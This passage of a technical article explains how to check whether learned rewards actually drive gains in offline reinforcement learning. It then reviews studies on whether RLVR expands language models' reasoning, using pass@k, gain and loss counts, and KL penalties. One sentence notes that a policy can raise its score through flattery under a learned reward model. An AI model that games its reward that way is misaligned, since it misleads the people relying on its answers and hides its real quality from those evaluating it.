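where Ĵ is the expected return under whatever reward the data contain, and c is 1 for a state-action pair outside the data's support and 0 otherwise. The constraint covers the whole run. The clone in the grid world takes only recorded actions, yet it ends up in a state with no recorded action at all. If every policy that satisfies the constraint is nearly optimal under the true reward, the reward in the data hardly matters.

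Such a policy can also be bad. Suppose someone stops each grid-world recording when the agent reaches the key, without marking this as a success, and lets the lava recordings run to the end. Even with the correct reward, the pessimistic value after reaching the key would then be below −10, so the extra 1 for the key could not make up for it and the learner would choose the lava. Li and colleagues warn that when the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants, even the right reward may not produce the right behavior. They add that offline learning can reproduce social biases in its data, and that changing the reward labels may not easily correct them.

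When every reward is zero, optimizing with only a KL penalty in each state gives the reference policy. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) shows that advantage-weighted regression likewise becomes behavior cloning. If such a method beats its clone with zero rewards, the gain must come from something else, such as pessimistic value estimates or random variation between training runs.

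### Datasets where the reward matters

A learned reward can look successful on a dataset where almost any reward would do. Shin and colleagues measured this problem on 17 D4RL datasets. They trained policies with the true reward, with zeros, and with the dataset's average reward at every step, and also scored a policy that acts randomly. Their degradation score is

(true-reward score − best uninformed score) / (true-reward score − worst uninformed score),

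with a minimum of zero, where the uninformed scores are those of the random policy and of the policies trained on zeros or the average reward. On a medium-sized maze, the true reward gave 134.6, and the uninformed scores ranged from 30.5 to 44.8, for a degradation of 86 percent. On the medium Hopper data, the average reward slightly outperformed the true one, so the degradation was zero. Only five of the 17 datasets reached their threshold of 20 percent. The reward mattered most when the recordings were random or covered several tasks.

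Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new datasets to test learned rewards more strictly. In one button-pressing task, the true reward led to success 88 percent of the time, while a standard reward model trained on 500 comparisons led to success 10 percent of the time. Their method, which arranges recordings in ranked lists, reached 67 percent. In a drawer-opening task, however, the standard model reached 98 percent, so that task could not distinguish a good method from an ordinary one.

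More recent studies still use D4RL. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compare five ways of learning a reward from 60 comparisons, with policies trained on the true reward as the reference point. The learned rewards differed in how well they predicted new comparisons, but the policies trained on them performed about equally well, on par with or slightly below those trained on the true reward. Zhou and Biyik take this as evidence that their learned rewards are good enough for training policies. The same result would also occur if the optimizer made little use of the reward. Distinguishing the two explanations requires a comparison with policies trained on an uninformative reward, such as all zeros.

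*SR-Reward* (2025) infers a reward from demonstrations and compares the resulting policies with a behavior-cloned policy and with policies trained on the true reward. These comparisons can show that the whole system works, but not that the inferred reward is responsible, because on the medium Hopper data, policies trained with every reward set to zero also beat the cloned policy and matched those trained on the true reward.

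### Comparisons to run

The following comparisons separate the main sources of a gain. Each requires some trustworthy measure of true performance, at least for evaluation.

- A plain clone shows what copying achieves without a reward. This can be a lot. The medium-expert Walker2d recordings averaged 82.7, and the clone that Li and colleagues trained on them scored 103.0.
- A clone of only the best demonstrations shows what a user could gain by discarding the bad ones. If true outcomes aren't available, the user can rank the recordings by inferred reward, and the comparison then shows whether optimization adds anything to simple filtering.
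- The same optimizer with a constant or shuffled reward shows what the algorithm and the data achieve without useful reward information. If runs can end early, the constant should be zero, because a positive constant favors long runs and a negative one favors short runs. Shuffling assigns the inferred rewards to the wrong steps at random. It keeps their range and spread, so the optimizer still works with numbers of the same size.
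- Several constraint strengths show whether the policy depends on the reward at all. Under a very strong constraint, any reward gives roughly the reference policy. As the constraint weakens, a useful reward should pull ahead of a shuffled one, until its own errors become too costly.
- Scores for both the average and the best demonstration show what kind of improvement the policy made. Beating the average may only mean making fewer random mistakes. Beating the best recording is harder, but it doesn't prove that the reward was right either. In the D-REX experiments, a reward of 1 per step did so in three of seven Atari games.

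To measure the reward's contribution, researchers should keep everything else the same, including the amount of tuning. On the medium-replay Hopper data, Brandfonbrener and colleagues scored 71, 77 and 94 with three ways of turning estimates of the demonstrator's values into a policy. Researchers who changed the optimizer along with the reward could mistake a difference of that size for the reward's contribution.

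### A worked example

Suppose a team trains a warehouse robot from recordings of an operator and reports a score of 70, compared with the operator's average of 40. The scores in this table are invented. Rows with three scores show results for a strong, medium and weak constraint, respectively.

| Policy or recording | Score |
|---|---|
| Average demonstration | 40 |
| Best demonstration | 78 |
| Plain clone | 47 |
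| Clone of the best tenth, ranked by inferred reward | 58 |
| Optimizer with constant reward | 49 / 65 / 57 |
| Optimizer with shuffled reward | 48 / 64 / 55 |
| Optimizer with inferred reward | 50 / 66 / 70 |
| Optimizer with true reward | 52 / 74 / 84 |

The headline gain is 30 points, or 75 percent. Plain cloning accounts for 7 of those points, leaving 23. Cloning only the top tenth of runs by inferred reward brings the score to 58, so the inferred reward contains some information about which runs are good. The full optimizer adds another 12 points.

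The optimizer still reaches 65 with a constant reward and a medium constraint. The inferred reward therefore adds only 5 points to the best result without it, a sixth of the headline gain. Pessimism apparently gives much of the same benefit as filtering, perhaps because the operator's bad runs tended to end early.

The inferred reward leads the constant one by 13 points under the weak constraint, but that lead alone overstates the inferred reward's value, because a team without a useful reward would have chosen the medium constraint. The lead under the medium constraint is 1 point, which leaves out the inferred reward's main benefit of letting the team loosen the constraint further.

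Even the 5 points are uncertain. If each score averages five training runs with a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of the difference is 4 × √(2/5), or about 2.5. The team also picked the best constraint strengths after seeing the scores, so it should repeat the comparison with new training runs. The policy's score of 70 is below the operator's best run of 78, although that run may have been partly lucky.

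With the true reward, the policy reaches 84, which is 19 points above the best result with a constant reward. The 5-point gain from the inferred reward is therefore about a quarter of what a correct reward could have added. If the policy had reached only 66 with the true reward, a small gain from the inferred reward would have been weak evidence about its quality, because even a perfect reward could hardly have improved the policy on that data.

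## A case to judge: language models trained from a reference model

Developers typically build a language model in two stages that resemble anchored optimization. The model first learns to predict human text, which is behavior cloning with a huge number of writers as demonstrators. This base model serves as the reference policy. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, with or without a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. Researchers have measured in detail how far the second stage takes a model beyond the first.

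### Where the analogy stops

The experiments below use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from a program rather than from demonstrations. The program gives a response 1 if its final answer is correct or its code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, points out that a policy can't raise its score through flattery, as it can with a learned reward model, but that the method needs tasks with checkable answers.

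The model also learns online, from new responses that the program checks throughout training, so it can correct its overestimates. These experiments therefore mostly test the effect of the starting point. An offline learner with an inferred reward is also limited by its starting point, and it has other limitations too.

Support works differently too. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model gives every permitted sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) a probability above zero. No solution is therefore strictly outside its support, but training can't reward a solution the model never samples.

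GRPO, the algorithm used in most of these experiments, samples a group of responses to each problem. It scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one response in eight is correct, it scores 2.65 and each wrong one scores −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 99.2 percent of its groups of eight contain no correct response.

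### Pass@k

A model's accuracy on a single attempt does not distinguish a problem it rarely solves from one it cannot solve. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. To estimate it for one problem, an evaluator draws n responses, counts the c correct ones, and calculates

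1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 3 correct responses out of 10, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 percent of the time, while a trained model solves one of them 90 percent of the time and never solves the other. The trained model scores higher at pass@1, by 45 percent to 5, but the base model scores higher at pass@100, by 99 percent to 50. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k at a large k measures how many it can solve at all.

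Reach depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its chance of success could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Some successes may also be lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing uniformly at random would answer 64 percent of the problems correctly within 1,024 attempts. Evaluators can check the reasoning by hand or use programming problems, where guesses seldom pass the tests.

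### Evidence that training mostly improves reliability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RLVR-trained versions, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained version 19. The base model solved all 19 of those too, so training gained no problems and lost four. In a sample of programming problems, training gained one and lost four.

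After removing problems that were easy to guess, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. They found valid reasoning for five of six problems that the base model solved, leaving aside one ambiguous case, and for four of six that the trained model solved. Guessing therefore does not explain the base model's success on these problems.

Longer training made the trade-off worse. On held-out mathematics problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2 percent to 25.1 percent after 150 steps and 28.3 percent after 450, while pass@256 fell from 69.1 percent to 68.3 percent and then to 63.9 percent.

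Wu and colleagues counted gains and losses across about 3,000 questions in mathematics, science, logic, programming and factual knowledge, with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. The table compares each trained model with the model it started from.

| Trained model | Both solved | Gained | Lost | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
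| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model. Some of the gains and losses are due to chance, because a model may solve a very hard question in one set of attempts but not in another. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain the imbalance in the ProRL models.

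Measuring improvement by whether a model can solve a problem within thousands of attempts is also a demanding standard. On a hard graph-coloring task, ProRL raised the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) from 12 to 96 percent. The table counts no gain, because both the reference model and the trained model reached 100 percent within 2,048 attempts, but a user who wants one right answer would see a very large improvement.

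As with the chess models, a small share of the choices can account for most of the improvement. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4 percent of positions, recovered 90.5 percent of the trained model's gain in pass@1.

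At 256 attempts, the base and trained models scored almost the same, at 61.6 and 61.4 percent, while the hybrid reached 67.5 percent. The trained model had therefore learned useful choices that did not show up in its own pass@256. However, the hybrid's lead over the base model could be chance, and the hybrid has to run both models at every token.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) varied the strategies a model was taught before reinforcement learning. They taught versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles in an unfamiliar notation by working forward from the start, backward from the result, or in either direction at random. They then trained each version on longer puzzles with a verifiable reward. The forward-only model leveled off at about 60 percent accuracy and the backward-only model at about 50 percent. The model taught both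 strategies learned which puzzles each one suited and exceeded 95 percent. No new strategy appeared in any of the runs.

### Evidence of new solutions

ProRL, a 2025 project led by NVIDIA researchers, is the usual counterexample. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. In tests by Wu and colleagues, version 2 of the model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics. On three types of puzzle, version 1 outperformed the starting model at every number of attempts tested. Long training on varied tasks produced some new solutions, although the same models lost more solutions than they gained.

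In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report a much larger change. They adapted an old computer game about sorting robots into a programming language that no model could have seen. A 4-billion-parameter model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and failed all 12,800 times, so its average success rate was probably below 0.03 percent.

Ordinary RLVR did not improve the model, because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. After about 100 steps this stopped helping. The model still almost never wrote a fully correct program, but it now did so often enough to learn from the all-or-nothing reward. When they switched to that reward, success stayed below 1 percent for about 450 more steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100 percent. The trained model solved the whole test set.

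In other experiments, models combined familiar skills in new ways. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed one pattern of arithmetic, and every longer pattern built on it, from the training problems. The trained model learned to use these patterns anyway. The base model sometimes wrote them, but very rarely for the right puzzle, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training.

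How much a model improves depends partly on the problems it is trained on. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), reinforcement learning on three-step problems raised accuracy on unseen four-step problems by 37.8 points, but training on single steps raised it by only 10.0. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69 percent accuracy, compared with 40 percent after ordinary training, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78 percent, compared with 58. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that models learn to combine skills this way only if they have learned the individual skills first.

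In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved individual mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a different kind of solution. Sun and colleagues' models also did better on harder and recombined problems than on ones that needed an unconventional approach.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the base models could already do. The 7-billion-parameter model that Yue and colleagues tested solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems before any reinforcement learning, so training could add at most seven. The base model given the robot-sorting puzzles solved none of them, so training could add them all.

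Whether the model received any reward on the hard problems also matters. *POPE* (2026) reports that training stalls on problems the model almost never solves, while the model continues to sharpen its answers to easy ones. Sun and colleagues overcame this by giving partial credit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they selected 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained it on the teacher's solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while with plain RLVR it fell by 0.5. Here the new ideas came at least partly from new demonstrations. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a model could solve a wider range of problems after learning from a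 stronger model's solutions.

Longer training alone is not enough. Wu and colleagues followed one model through 300 steps of training on mathematics, and its pass@256 on an olympiad benchmark fell from 88 to 80 percent. ProRL trained for far longer, but it also used more varied tasks and measures to keep the model exploring, so training time alone does not explain its gains.

The studies also define "new" differently. Krishnamurthy and colleagues looked for a strategy missing from the earlier training, while Sun and colleagues looked for problems that the model had never solved. A model that combines two known skills for the first time would pass the second test but might fail the first.

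These experiments used models of about 1 to 32 billion parameters, so they are a weak guide to the limits of the largest current systems. AI systems have now solved open problems in mathematics, for which there was no human proof to copy, so systems that began as imitators can go beyond what people have demonstrated. But we can't tell from these proofs how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning. A system that can check proofs reliably needs to find only one correct proof in many attempts, so a base model's rare successes could be enough.

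### What an explicit penalty does

Many developers now use a very small KL penalty or none. They reason that a model learning to write long solutions has to move far from its starting point anyway (*RL-PLUS*, 2025).

GRPO training often collapses after many steps, with accuracy falling sharply. In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.04 delayed the collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. They conclude that the strong penalty kept the model too close to the base model.

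We would not predict this from the anchored optimum alone. With a reward of 0 or 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), which is about 72 billion at β = 0.04. A model at that optimum would almost always solve a problem that the base model solved once in a million attempts. The penalty more likely limited gains during training, by discouraging every change to the model's writing, including harmless ones, which slowed the search for better solutions. Similar penalties don't always prevent large gains. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.05, and their model with both strategies still exceeded 95 percent.

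The odds formula implies that a penalty should preserve variety among equally correct answers. In a small simulation by Nicolicioiu and colleagues with two equally rewarded groups of actions, GRPO kept both groups at every positive coefficient they tried. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in a language model, where a coefficient of 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but made pass@128 much lower. This is a single comparison, but it suggests we can't count on a small penalty to preserve reach. ProRL combined its penalty with periodic re-centering, so its results do not isolate the effect of either.

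A model may stay fairly close to where it began even without a penalty. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that each policy-gradient update changes the policy only slightly in KL divergence, because the model takes small steps based on its own recent responses. In the models they examined, RLVR left 36 to 92 percent of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 19 percent for supervised fine-tuning. Part of this difference comes from rounding, because many changes are too small for the storage format to record.

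As with re-centering, though, many small updates can add up to a large change. Nicolicioiu and colleagues think trained models usually stay close to the base model because developers rarely train them to convergence. If so, a developer who removes the penalty still limits the distance by deciding when to stop training.

### Gains from random rewards

Wu and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Shao and others in which RLVR seemed to improve some language models even when the rewards were noisy or spurious and had little to do with whether the answers were right. They take this as a reason to ask whether ordinary gains reflect better reasoning or just stronger existing habits.

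A reward that doesn't depend on the response favors no response on average, so a consistent gain must come from something else in the training. One possible source is clipping, which GRPO uses to keep updates small. At a common setting, clipping prevents an update from raising a token's probability further once it has risen by 20 percent, or lowering it further once it has fallen by 20 percent. A token with a probability of 1 percent stops rising at 1.2 percent, but one at 90 percent can rise to 100 percent without reaching the limit, while its decreases still stop at 72 percent. Random updates can therefore gradually make likely tokens more likely.

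Krishnamurthy and colleagues also say that spurious rewards amplify behavior from pretraining. They explain amplification as the model selecting the strategy best suited to each problem, but this can't fully explain the effect of spurious rewards, because a random reward contains no information about which strategy works. Like sharpening, amplification helps only if the behavior the model already tends toward is good.

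Some of the effect of ordinary training is also easy to reproduce without any information about the answer. Zhang and colleagues made their base model begin every solution with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Its accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 10.0 to 13.2 percent, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning.

The base model's habits explain less of the gain on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues also used a sampling method that favors whole solutions to which the base model already assigns high probability. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, this recovered 18 to 27 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning for three models. On the AIME problems, it gave no consistent improvement. A random-reward run is therefore a useful control for language models too, especially on benchmarks where the base model already does fairly well.
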